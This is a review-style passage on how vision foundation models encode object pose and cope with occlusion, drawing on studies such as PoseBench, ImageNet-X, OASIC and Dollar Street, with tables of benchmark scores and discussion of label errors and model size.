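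In very simple scenes of two spheres, linear predictors recovered the viewing direction to within a few degrees from all eight models tested, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. Ding then moved the camera outside the range used to fit the predictors. Seven of the eight models, including CLIP and SigLIP, still gave errors of only 6 to 8 degrees. A small network working from measured sizes and shadows had been just as accurate inside the range, but its error rose to 63 degrees outside it, where guessing would give 90. The encoders had therefore captured something more general than those measurements. With scanned household objects, however, the models encoded direction differently for each pair of objects.

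The same kind of encoder that misnames a tipped-over truck can hold good information about where the camera is. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) found that the rotation of household objects could be predicted about equally well from every model it tested, with predictions explaining roughly 70% of the variation. Accuracy also depends on how the predictor uses the encoder's vectors. For the direction of a person's head, the variation explained using DINOv2 rose from 53% to 89% when the predictor could learn which patches to weight most heavily.

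Features that stay stable across viewpoints don't guarantee that an encoder captures a scene's 3D structure. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), DINOv2 matched points between views very well but captured the scene's overall 3D properties poorly.

### PoseBench and model size

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) reports the widest test of pose awareness, on 31 models from 10 families with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. It covers 125 objects, including toys, household goods and industrial parts, each rendered in 162 known poses. The test uses the encoder's vectors, without training a predictor, to find the renderings closest in pose to another picture of the same object.

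It works as follows:

1. Crop the picture to the object and discard the background patches.
2. For each remaining patch, find the most similar patch in a rendering. Drop matches with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and average the rest.
3. Rank the 162 renderings by this average.
4. Compare the ranking with the true angles between poses.

If *R*<sub>a</sub> and *R*<sub>b</sub> are the rotation matrices of two poses, the angle between them is

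*d* = arccos((trace(*R*<sub>a</sub><sup>T</sup>*R*<sub>b</sub>) − 1) ÷ 2),

and their true similarity is 1 − *d*/180°. A rendering 45 degrees off counts 0.75, and one facing the opposite way counts 0. For symmetric objects, such as a plain cylinder, *d* is the smallest angle over all the poses that look the same. The final score adds up the true similarities of the five top-ranked renderings, dividing the one in place *i* by log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1) so that the first places weigh most. Dividing by the best possible total puts a perfect ranking at 1.

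The table gives average scores for some of the families, using the last layer of each network.

| Family | Training | Rendered pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.912 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Supervised ViT | Class labels | 0.841 | 0.571 |
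| DeiT III | Class labels | 0.879 | 0.524 |

Even networks trained only to name objects ordered the rendered poses quite well, so their training had not erased pose information. Differences between the model families appeared on real photographs, where lighting, clutter and occlusion also vary. MAE came second in this table, although it was by far the weakest network when Ibrahim and colleagues fitted classifiers to frozen vectors. MAE is trained to reconstruct images, which requires details that aren't needed to name them.

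The DINO models did well both here and in the test by Lilova and colleagues, which scores models higher if their patch vectors don't change with viewpoint. This is probably because the right pose in PoseBench can be identified from which parts are visible. If the patch on a drill's trigger has a similar vector from every side, a photo that shows the trigger will best match the renderings that also show it.

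Yeasmin and colleagues describe the effect of model size as non-monotonic, meaning that scores don't rise steadily with parameters. In their main example, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters scored 0.777 on real photographs, while a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion scored 0.771. (These scores use each network's best layer, so they are higher than the family averages.) The difference of 0.006 is well within chance, and the best DINOv2 and DINOv3 models of all sizes were statistically indistinguishable. The data therefore support the conclusion that fifty times the parameters brought no measurable gain, but not that the smaller model is better.

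The pair differs in more than size. DINOv3 uses a newer method and a larger training set, and its small version was distilled from the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

Model size hardly affected how well the networks ordered the poses of a given object, perhaps because the test supplies renderings of that object, so the network doesn't have to identify it. Size mattered far more on ObjectNet, where DINOv3's accuracy rose steeply as its models grew to 300 million parameters.

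The layer with the strongest pose information also differed between renderings and photographs. On renderings, 22 of the 31 models did best a little under halfway through the network, and the last layer was almost never the best. On photographs, the best layer was usually either about 70% of the way through or the last. A test that reads only the final layer can therefore underestimate how much pose information an encoder retains.

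Yeasmin and colleagues grouped the real photographs by how much of the object was visible. As objects became more hidden, DINOv2's score fell the least. Scores fell the most for the supervised ViT and for BEiT, which, like DINOv2, learns by filling in hidden patches. DeiT III's score barely changed, but it was only 0.53 to 0.57 at every level of visibility.

They then tested whether a network's errors clustered around the right pose by blending each rendering's score with those of renderings in similar poses. Blending helps if the errors are scattered around the right pose and hurts if they are far from it. On photographs, it improved the ranking in 73% of cases overall. When no more than a quarter of the object was visible, it improved 53% of rankings and worsened 41%. With so little visible, the top-ranked poses were often too far from the true one for their neighbours to correct them.

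## Removed image patches and real occluding objects

Hiding part of an object also makes it harder to name. The tests described so far provide little evidence about this, because ObjectNet's photographers rarely let anything cover the object and most of the artificial pictures showed it whole. Researchers have tested occlusion either by blanking out parts of a picture or by using pictures in which a real or pasted object (an occluder) partly covers the target. Recent models appear almost unaffected by blanked-out parts but much more affected by occluders.

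### How a transformer copes with missing patches

A vision transformer's class token collects information from the patches of the picture, 196 of them in the standard case. In simplified form, it computes

*z* = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>, with π<sub>i</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>),

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of patch *i* and *s*<sub>i</sub> is a score for how relevant that patch is. The weights π<sub>i</sub> always add up to 1. Suppose a dog's face has a weight of 0.5, its body 0.3 and the grass 0.2. If someone blacks out the face and its score drops very low, the weights of the body and the grass rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The class token still receives a mixture of real patches, only a different one.

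A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 instead slides small filters across the picture, and the filters combine neighbouring positions in the same proportions whatever they contain. A black square creates sharp false edges, and the network has no direct way to give them less weight.

### Removing patches at random

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out patches in ImageNet's test images. With a random half of the patches removed, DeiT-S, a 22-million-parameter transformer trained only on ImageNet, still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, got 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes. With 90% of the patches removed, the larger DeiT-B got 37%.

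Naseer and colleagues found the same difference when they correlated each network's final vector for the intact picture with its vector for the damaged one. With a quarter of the patches missing, the correlation was 0.90 for DeiT-B and 0.32 for ResNet-50. With three quarters missing, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.07, respectively.

A score of 0.1% is suspiciously low for pictures that are still half visible, and another of their experiments suggests why. They shrank each whole picture to 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black frame 224 pixels wide. ResNet-50 got only 5.4% right, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. Shrinking makes objects harder to recognise, but probably not that much harder, so much of ResNet-50's collapse seems to be caused by the black areas rather than by the missing information.

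Accuracy also depends on the size and position of the gaps. In the main experiment, the black squares matched the transformers' own patches exactly, so the remaining patches were intact. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the squares off this grid, most transformers kept a similar lead over ResNet-50, but ViT-L, which has 300 million parameters, lost a lot of accuracy. Removing single pixels instead of patches lowered accuracy further. With much larger squares, on a 4 by 4 grid, the transformers' lead shrank considerably.

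Random removal is also a mild form of occlusion. An object that fills 40% of the frame covers about 78 of the 196 patches. Removing half the patches at random leaves about 39 of those, scattered over the whole object, and removing 90% still leaves about eight. A wall covering half the picture could hide the object completely. High accuracy under random removal therefore shows that the evidence for a label is spread over many patches and that the model can use almost any sample of them, but it is only weak evidence that the model would recognize a car parked behind a wall.

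### What surviving removal of the object means

Naseer and colleagues also chose patches by importance, using the attention weights of DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, to estimate how much "foreground information" each patch held. They removed either the most or the least important patches. DeiT-B got 81.7% of intact pictures right and 75.5% with half the patches removed at random. It got 68.1% and 71.3% when they removed half the information from the foreground or from the background, but their labels don't make clear which score belongs to which condition. They count both results as evidence of robustness.

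A model that still labels an image "duck" after the pond has been removed is probably recognising the duck. If the duck has been removed and the label is still "duck", there are at least two explanations. Much of the duck may still be visible, since 10% of the pixels can hold half of the foreground information. Or the model may be inferring the duck from the pond, which Xiao and colleagues showed is possible with their background-only networks. If none of the object is left, high accuracy is a sign that the model is using a shortcut, such as the background or possibly the shape of the blacked-out area.

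High or low accuracy after foreground removal is therefore hard to interpret. Human scores on the same damaged pictures would help, as would a version with the surroundings taken from another class, but Naseer and colleagues used neither control.

The problem is worse for multimodal language models, which can also use the wording of the question. In *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024) applied the same three kinds of removal to three such models from the LLaVA family. On questions about textbook-style diagrams, the models still gave some correct answers with 50 to 70% of the patches missing. Lee and colleagues call this performance robust but warn that the questions were multiple choice, so the models may have favoured certain options.

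Another of their experiments strengthens that doubt. They replaced the pictures in a test of visual mathematics with generated ones that had lost most of the numbers and exact shapes. LLaVA-1.5's score fell only from 24.7% to 22.9%, because it had hardly been using the pictures. It answered "1" to 81% of the questions that allowed a free answer, and many of those asked for the smallest value, for which 1 is a good guess. LLaVA-OneVision, which had far more training on visual questions, fell from 61.8% to 37.0%. LLaVA-1.5 was also much worse than its own encoder, CLIP, at naming things, averaging 38.2% over seven sets of pictures against 67.4% for CLIP alone.

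*Beyond the Visible* (2025) directly tests multimodal models on occlusion, including whether they notice it and can work out what is hidden. Accuracy depended on how much was covered, and only one of 22 models answered a question about a case with 44% covered. Many models tended to say that nothing was hidden when something was. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its overall score from 54.5 to 59.6.

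### Solid and scattered cover

Web-trained encoders keep much of their accuracy when a solid obstacle hides part of the object. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-style models on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, covered with grey in five patterns. The patterns were an area that spread across the picture behind a vertical edge, six widening bars, squares on a 10 by 10 grid, thin streaks imitating rain, and dots one to three pixels wide imitating snow. Each pattern covered 0% to 100% of the picture in steps of 5%.

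Their measure is the normalized area under the curve (NAUC):

NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of cover ÷ accuracy with nothing covered.

A model that lost no accuracy would score 100%. The measure slightly inflates weak models' scores, because guessing among 18 classes gives 5.6% accuracy even when nothing is visible, and 5.6% is a larger fraction of a low starting accuracy. The table shows zero-shot results. CLIPA is a family of CLIP-style models trained on DataComp-1B.

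| Model | Accuracy, nothing covered | NAUC, sliding edge | NAUC, bars | NAUC, grid | NAUC, snow | NAUC, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ResNet-50x4 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 75.0% | 60.6% | 57.5% | 50.2% | 45.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | 65.2% | 76.5% | 71.8% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 61.7% |
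| CLIPA ViT-G/14 | 68.5% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 75.2% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| PE L/14 | 81.0% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| PE G/14 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 71.4% | 69.3% |

The sliding edge affects all the models similarly, although their starting accuracy ranges from 31% to 88.5%. It hides part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. Rain and snow reduce accuracy far more. With about 80% of the image covered, PE L's accuracy fell by 21.6 points with bars and 60.2 points with rain.

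A likely reason is that a transformer can ignore a whole patch but not part of one. If the covered 20% of a picture lies along one edge, about 80% of the patches remain clean. If tiny dots cover 20%, practically every patch contains some, so the attention weights have almost no clean patches to favour. This also limits what the original patch-removal experiment can show about rain, fences or leaves.

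van Woerden and colleagues then adapted CLIPA's ViT-L/14 to the vehicles with 16 training pictures per class. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 55.6% to 84.0% with a linear classifier and to 93.3% with full fine-tuning. NAUC under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0% and 44.5% respectively, which they describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The trade-off comes mostly from dividing by clean accuracy. Multiplying each NAUC by the matching clean accuracy recovers the average accuracy over all levels of snow, which is 30.0% for the zero-shot model, 30.2% for the linear classifier and 41.5% after full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning made the model better in snow. The linear classifier did do worse than the zero-shot model when 30% of the picture was covered, getting 43.1% right compared with 49.1%.

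Unlike grey cover, real occluders such as leaves and rubble also have textures that can distract a model. To measure this effect, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, fine-tuned DINOv2 to tell 196 car models apart. They then covered parts of the test pictures with smooth irregular blobs, filled with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, rubble or smoke. With the same amount of car hidden, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey did, and the effect of smoke was in between or close to that of grey. Heat maps suggested that the model kept attending to the visible car when the cover was grey, but that its attention shifted towards the leaves when the cover was foliage.

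Their remedy works in four steps:

1. Compare the patches of the test picture with patches from clean pictures of cars, and flag whatever looks unfamiliar.
2. Paint the flagged areas grey.
3. Estimate from the same comparison how much of the picture is covered.
4. Pass the picture to whichever of several copies of the model was fine-tuned with about that much random grey cover.

Averaged over levels of cover, accuracy was 23.7 points higher than for a model fine-tuned only on clean cars. Fine-tuning on cars behind foliage, without the other steps, had gained only 5.2 points. So a good part of the lost accuracy came from the cover distracting the model and could be recovered, at least for cars with pasted cover. Step 1, which tells cover from car, is less reliable when most of the car is hidden, which is when it matters most. On foliage, its score (50 is guessing) fell from 95.6 with 20% of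 the car covered to 66.8 with 80% covered.

### Real occluding objects, with people for comparison

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because occlusion hides features that help identify an object. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) estimated this unavoidable loss by testing people. They cropped 88,000 pictures of 23 classes, such as tiger, parrot and zebra, from videos in which objects actually pass in front of one another. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them only on unoccluded crops. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst. In the table, Mixup and CutMix are training methods that blend two pictures or paste part of one into another.

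| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer) with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

People lost 14.7 points when more than half of the object was hidden, and the best network lost 16.8. The final 2.8-point gap between them is about five of the 184 pictures at that level, so it could be chance. CompositionalNet, a network designed specifically for occlusion, came last. Networks that did well on fully visible objects also did well on partly hidden ones, and Kassaw and colleagues found no model with an advantage specific to occlusion.

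Real occluders looked much harder than artificial ones in the full test set. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin-B with Mixup correctly identified 59.7% of objects behind real occluders and 73 to 79% behind pasted boxes and objects. Much of that gap probably came from poor images, because the real crops were often small or blurred as well. After Kassaw and colleagues filtered out small and blurred crops for the human test, the same network got 77.2% right at that level of occlusion.

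The results were different for fences and foliage. In a follow-up with five new observers for each experiment, people and Swin-B did about equally well when solid boxes covered most of the picture. With grids or slanting lines, Swin-B fell about 9 points further behind people. Occluders four pixels wide or smaller hurt it more than they hurt people, while 16-pixel ones made little difference. Swin's patches are typically four pixels wide, so this agrees with the results for rain and snow on CLIP-style models.

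None of these networks had web-scale pretraining. There seems to be no published test comparing people with web-trained encoders on photographs with real occluders, so nobody knows whether the small remaining gap has closed.

### Architecture, training and scale

The three OpenAI models in the vehicle test give the cleanest comparison of architectures because they share the same training data. ViT-B/16, a transformer, and the convolutional network were equally accurate on clean pictures, but the transformer kept far more of its accuracy in snow (60.0% against 38.2%) and only slightly more with the sliding edge (74.8% against 72.2%). Attention therefore seems to help with scattered cover.

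The comparison between DeiT and ResNet-50 is less controlled because DeiT was trained on heavily altered images. Kassaw and colleagues' results show how much such training can matter. With black boxes over up to half of the object, DeiT-B got 86.2% right, ResNet-50 75.5% and a plain ViT only 36.7%. The plain ViT has essentially the same architecture as DeiT and had matched ResNet-50 on intact objects, so the transformer design alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

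Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, isolated one feature of training. They started from the method behind DINOv2, in which a student network learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself, the teacher. The student has to match the teacher's output for the whole picture and also for patches that it can't see. Dai and colleagues showed that the whole-picture signal reaches patch *i* through the class token in proportion to its weight:

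gradient for *v*<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub>*g*,

where *g* is the gradient for the class token's mixture *z*. Patches that already have a high weight, such as a cat's eyes, get most of the training signal, and the rest of the cat gets little. Their change was to mix 10% of the teacher's whole-picture output into the target for every hidden patch.

Both versions had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet. Each then labelled pictures with up to 90% of their patches hidden, by finding the most similar training pictures. The new version did better at every level, and its lead grew as more patches were hidden. It also kept a clear lead when the hidden patches were those with the highest attention weights. On intact pictures, the two versions differed by less than a point at all three network sizes. The extra robustness must come from the training target, since nothing else changed.

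It is less clear that this robustness comes from recognising the object. The new target pushes every hidden patch, including the grass around a cow, towards the label of the whole picture. That could teach the model to see the rest of the cow or to expect cows wherever there is grass, and hiding patches can't show which it learned. Dai and colleagues note that strong mixing may confuse patches in scenes with several objects.

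Hiding patches during training does not guarantee robustness either, as the contrast between DINOv2 and BEiT in Yeasmin and colleagues' pose test showed. Gijzen and colleagues found that each copy of their model did best on test images with about as much occlusion as the maximum it had seen in fine-tuning, and no single copy was best at every level of occlusion.

The available comparisons only partly isolate the effect of parameter count. DeiT-S and DeiT-B share a training recipe, and with half the patches missing, accuracy rose from 70% with 22 million parameters to 75.5% with 86 million. Some of that gain arises because the larger network is more accurate on pictures in general. Among web-trained models, CLIPA's ViT-H and ViT-G come closest to a fair comparison, since both take pictures 336 pixels wide and were trained on DataComp-1B. Tripling the parameters raised NAUC by 3 to 4 points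 for rain and snow and by 8 for bars, but left it about the same for the sliding edge and the grid. With roughly 540 test pictures and a single run, the smaller differences could be noise. The larger gains within the PE family, from 56.0% to 76.6% on average, came with wider input pictures as well as more parameters.

No study appears to have varied only the number of training images and measured how well models handle occlusion, or varied only the number of parameters and tested on photographs with real occluders. The claim that bigger models handle hidden objects better rests on tests with blacked-out patches and grey patterns. In those tests, the training method made at least as much difference as size. At about 300 million parameters, PE L beat CLIPA's ViT-L by 6.7 points of average NAUC, though PE L also had the wider input.

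## Which factors cause errors in real photographs

Covering part of a picture with grey shows how occlusion affects a model, but not how often occlusion causes errors in ordinary photographs. That depends on how common occlusion is and on what else is unusual in the same pictures. For ImageNet-X, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had people record which factors were unusual in each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, then counted models' errors for each of these factors.

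### How annotators marked the factors

An annotator compared each photograph with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked every difference that applied from a list of 16. For a cow standing in the sea, one annotator ticked six, including pose, background and small size, and described the main difference as "beach, far-away". The list also includes texture (such as a shorn sheep), subcategory (an unusual type or breed), occlusion by another object, and occlusion by a person.

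Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the pictures and background for 71%, since two photographs rarely share a pose or a background. To find the main difference in each picture, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a language model to pick the ticked factor closest to the annotator's written description. The table gives the counts for some factors. The last column describes 209 models, for which they plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy.

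| Factor | Pictures with the factor ticked | Pictures where it is the main difference | Accuracy relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | Similar or higher |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 | Similar or higher |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 | Lower |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 | Lower |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | Lower |
| Blocked by an object | 219 | 80 | Lower |
| Blocked by a person | 105 | 60 | Lower, except for the best models |

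### Fewer errors, in much the same places

Accuracy on every factor rose with overall accuracy, and models trained on more images did better across the factors. This is partly arithmetic, because the annotated pictures are ImageNet's own test set, and a model with 100% overall accuracy would also have 100% on every factor. The error ratio, computed against the whole test set, shows whether the remaining errors are still concentrated on the same factors.

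Across 2,200 models, the error ratio (the error rate on pictures with a given factor divided by the overall error rate) was similar for networks that were supervised, supervised with more data, self-supervised or trained with methods meant to improve robustness. ResNet-50, with an overall accuracy of about 76%, had a ratio of 2.48 for texture, so it got roughly 60% of objects with an unusual texture wrong. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory, so it got about a third of those pictures wrong, compared with 16% overall. The transformer's error rate on objects with an unusual texture was nearly half that of ResNet-50, but its ratio was only slightly lower, at about 2.1 compared with 2.5.

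The ranking of the worst factors means little because some groups are tiny. Occlusion by an object is the main difference in only 80 pictures. At a ratio of 2.1, the transformer misses about 27 of them, and five more or fewer misses would change the ratio by 0.4.

A factor can have a high error ratio and still be linked to few errors. Texture, subcategory and the two kinds of occlusion are the main difference in a combined 1,009 pictures, which contain about 340 of the transformer's 8,000 errors, or 4%. Pose and background are the main difference in 60% of the pictures, so even with an error ratio of only 0.9, those pictures would contain over half of all errors. That would not show that pose or background caused the errors.

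The factors that cause errors also vary by class. For snakes and for ships and boats, the transformer's error ratio for occlusion was 3.0 to 3.6. Dog pictures vary more in pose than pictures of most other classes, but pose caused the transformer little trouble. Its mistakes on dogs were mainly in pictures that showed unusual breeds or included other objects.

### Why pose looks harmless here

This seems to contradict the tests with rendered objects. In those tests, unusual poses lowered scores by an average of 42 points across the networks that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, and all 38 networks on ObjectPose did worse. But "pose" means something much milder in ImageNet-X. An annotator ticked it when the object faced a different way than in typical pictures or sat in another part of the frame. The one-word summaries under it are terms such as "front-view", "side-view" and "facing-left". People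 rarely post photographs of, for example, a bus standing on its nose, so ImageNet has very few pictures of the kind that networks failed on in the rendered tests.

The ratio also can't rise much for a factor as common as pose. If a factor is present in 80% of the pictures, its ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if every error occurs in those pictures. Counting only each picture's main difference raises that limit to 3.3, but the poses are still ordinary, so ImageNet-X shows only that ordinary changes of pose add few errors.

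Standard training may directly expose models to mild changes in how objects appear. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 many times, varying only how strongly the training pictures were altered. Heavier random cropping, which moves the object around the frame and cuts parts of it off, made the network more robust to changes in pose and partial views but less robust to unusual subcategories. Heavier colour changes reduced errors from colour and brightness, and blurring reduced errors from texture. Both made pose errors more frequent.

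Another reason for caution is that some of the link between the factors and the errors probably comes from how the typical pictures were chosen. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the three per class that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence, and 115 better networks averaged 99.4% accuracy on these pictures. "Unusual" in ImageNet-X therefore means unlike the pictures that networks classify most easily, which need not be the ones a person would call typical.

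### What web-scale pretraining changes

CLIP-style models have somewhat different weaknesses. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared two supervised networks with two zero-shot CLIP models of the same size that were trained on 400 million LAION images. The CLIP models had lower error ratios, most clearly for shape, subcategory, texture, occlusion by an object and dark pictures. Texture had the highest ratio for all four models. When one object partly hid another, the models often named the one in front.

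Lower ratios are less impressive when the overall error rate is high. The CLIP models got about a third of ImageNet wrong, compared with 14.5% for the supervised networks. A supervised network with a texture ratio of 2 would therefore miss 29% of the oddly textured objects, while a CLIP model with a ratio of 1.5 would miss about 50%. High error rates also limit how large the ratio can be. A model that is wrong a third of the time can't have a ratio above 3 for any factor, because its error rate can't exceed 100%.

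Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, avoided this problem by measuring effective robustness on each of ten factors, against a line fitted to overall accuracy. Their paper is the earlier version of the study that found CLIP better on objects of unusual size and worse on unusual poses. CLIP models also did better than the line predicted on subcategory, colour, shape and texture, so their advantage on texture and subcategory remains in this fairer comparison. They did worse than predicted on partial views.

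CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend line on each factor. Using 25 times as many images from the same source raised accuracy but didn't change which factors were relatively hard. Models trained on OpenAI's private collection followed a different line, doing better than the LAION models on pose and background but worse on shape. This agrees with the earlier evidence that changing the mix of training images moves the line, while adding more images doesn't.

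Texture's place at the top of the list suggests that networks rely heavily on surface patterns. A common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models had a higher shape bias than ImageNet-trained networks, and that fine-tuning on ImageNet removed much of the difference. Fine-tuning on larger pictures lowered shape bias further. One LAION ViT-B/32 had an ImageNet accuracy of 83% and a shape bias of 0.45 at 224 pixels, compared with 85% and 0.33 at 384 pixels.

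The evidence on model size conflicts. Vishniakov and colleagues report that shape bias rises greatly with size, and cite 87% for a transformer with 22 billion parameters. But their larger CLIP models were also trained on five times as many images as the smaller ones. Among models trained on the same 80 million images, Tu and colleagues measured a shape bias of 54% for ViT-L/14 and 63% for the smaller ViT-B/32. On the ImageNet-X factors, Vishniakov and colleagues found that the training method mattered far more than the number of parameters.

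### Wrong labels fall on the same factors

A model can also be marked wrong because the label is wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues scored ImageNet's original labels against a later, corrected set, as if the labels were a model's answers. The original labels and the best models were least accurate on the same factors.

Label errors could produce a high error ratio on their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that 11% of all labels are wrong, but 23% of the labels on oddly textured objects are, because annotators also find those objects hard to name. A model that recognised every object correctly would then have an error ratio of about 2 for texture.

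The problem grows as models improve. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many of the photographs that classifiers miss have wrong labels:

θ = π*c* ÷ *f*,

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the missed photographs, π is their share in the whole set, *c* is the fraction of all wrongly labelled photographs that the classifiers miss, and *f* is the fraction of all photographs that they miss. On ImageNet, π is 11.1%. Among the photographs that a single ResNet-50 misses, θ is 28%. Only 3.8% of photographs defeat all 66 supervised classifiers that Guo combined, and for those θ is 61%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a *c* of about 21%, so roughly a fifth of the wrongly labelled photographs defeat every classifier, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

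Another 26% of the photographs that all the classifiers get wrong have a correct label but show several ImageNet objects, so a model may have identified a different one. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no model can identify, which is what a test of difficulty is meant to find. Rendered objects don't have this problem, because the experimenter chooses the 3D model and knows what it is.

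Guo's labels come from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 photographs and drew a box around each noticeable object. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class.

Correcting the labels doesn't remove the problem entirely, because networks have learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes. On photographs with one ImageNet class, EVA-02, a large network fine-tuned on ImageNet, matched the new label 96.9% of the time where the original label was correct and 35.6% where it was wrong. The photographs with wrong original labels are 9% of this group but account for about two thirds of EVA-02's errors. Some show things that are hard to tell apart, such as two desert snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. In others, EVA-02 is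 probably repeating a naming mistake it learned from similar training pictures.

The relabelling also gives factor-level results for recent models, though for different factors. Annotators marked objects that appear as a toy or drawing, objects that appear as a reflection, and objects that a person could identify only by reading text. The error ratios below, calculated from the published accuracies, compare each group with all photographs that show one ImageNet class.

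| Model | Error rate on all single-class photographs | Error ratio, toys and drawings | Error ratio, reflections | Error ratio, objects identified by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 11.2% | 1.87 | 0.78 | 1.60 |
| DINOv3 | 11.0% | 1.66 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02 | 8.5% | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 10.3% | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.1% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.57 |

Every model makes more errors on toys and drawings. The increase is smaller for models trained with language, which Volkov and colleagues attribute to that training. GPT-5.4's ratio is low partly because its overall error rate is high. It got 24.4% of the toys and drawings wrong, compared with 12.7% for EVA-02. Reading text lets a misleading word fool CLIP, but it can also help. In the last column, where the object can be named only by reading, SigLIP 2 makes far fewer errors than usual, while EfficientNetV2,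 which learned from class labels, makes more. Each group has only 228 to 410 photographs, so small differences could be due to chance.

These attributes do not include pose, background or occlusion. There also seems to be no ImageNet-X breakdown for models from 2025 or 2026, with or without corrected labels.

Wrong labels may also explain some of the errors on the other tests. Volkov and colleagues looked for pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed with each other but not with the label, and adjusted for how often the two models are wrong together on ImageNet. They estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures in the shared classes have wrong labels, as do at least 293 pictures in CounterAnimal. PE G misses about 2,200 of those ObjectNet pictures, so up to a fifth of its remaining errors could come from wrong labels.

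### Household photographs from around the world

Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of everyday things, such as toothbrushes, sofas and stoves, taken in homes in 54 countries and labelled with the household's income. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, annotated about 14,000 of them using the ImageNet-X method and its 16 factors.

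The factors behind the errors were similar to those above. The error ratio in these results is centred on zero, so the figures below include an added 1 for comparison with the ratios above. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, the ratio was 1.88 for texture, 1.76 for occlusion and 1.73 for small objects. Pose and background were again among the most frequently marked factors, but not among those with the highest error ratios. Other networks, including one pretrained on a billion images, had similar weaknesses.

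These factors vary with household income. Annotators marked texture as unusual in 10.2% of the photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. CLIP included the correct class in its top five answers less often for low-income homes, by 25.7 percentage points. Texture and occlusion were among the factors most associated with its errors in low-income homes, while small object size was the factor most associated with its errors in high-income homes.

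Gustafson and colleagues then tested whether texture was a cause by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. The second model's top-five accuracy was 4.1 points higher on low-income photographs marked for texture (29.3% against 25.2%) and 0.8 points higher on the whole set. Reliance on texture evidently caused some of the errors, though most remained.

Larger models have improved much less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. In zero-shot tests by Bolya and colleagues, SigLIP 2 scored 55.9% on Dollar Street with 0.1 billion parameters, 57.6% with 0.3 billion and 59.3% with 1.1 billion. The largest model made 8% fewer errors than the smallest, compared with 55% fewer on ObjectNet's shared classes. PE improved more, from 52.1% to 62.3%, which is 21% fewer errors, compared with 58% fewer on ObjectNet. The larger models also take larger images, so these gains can't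 all be attributed to parameter count.

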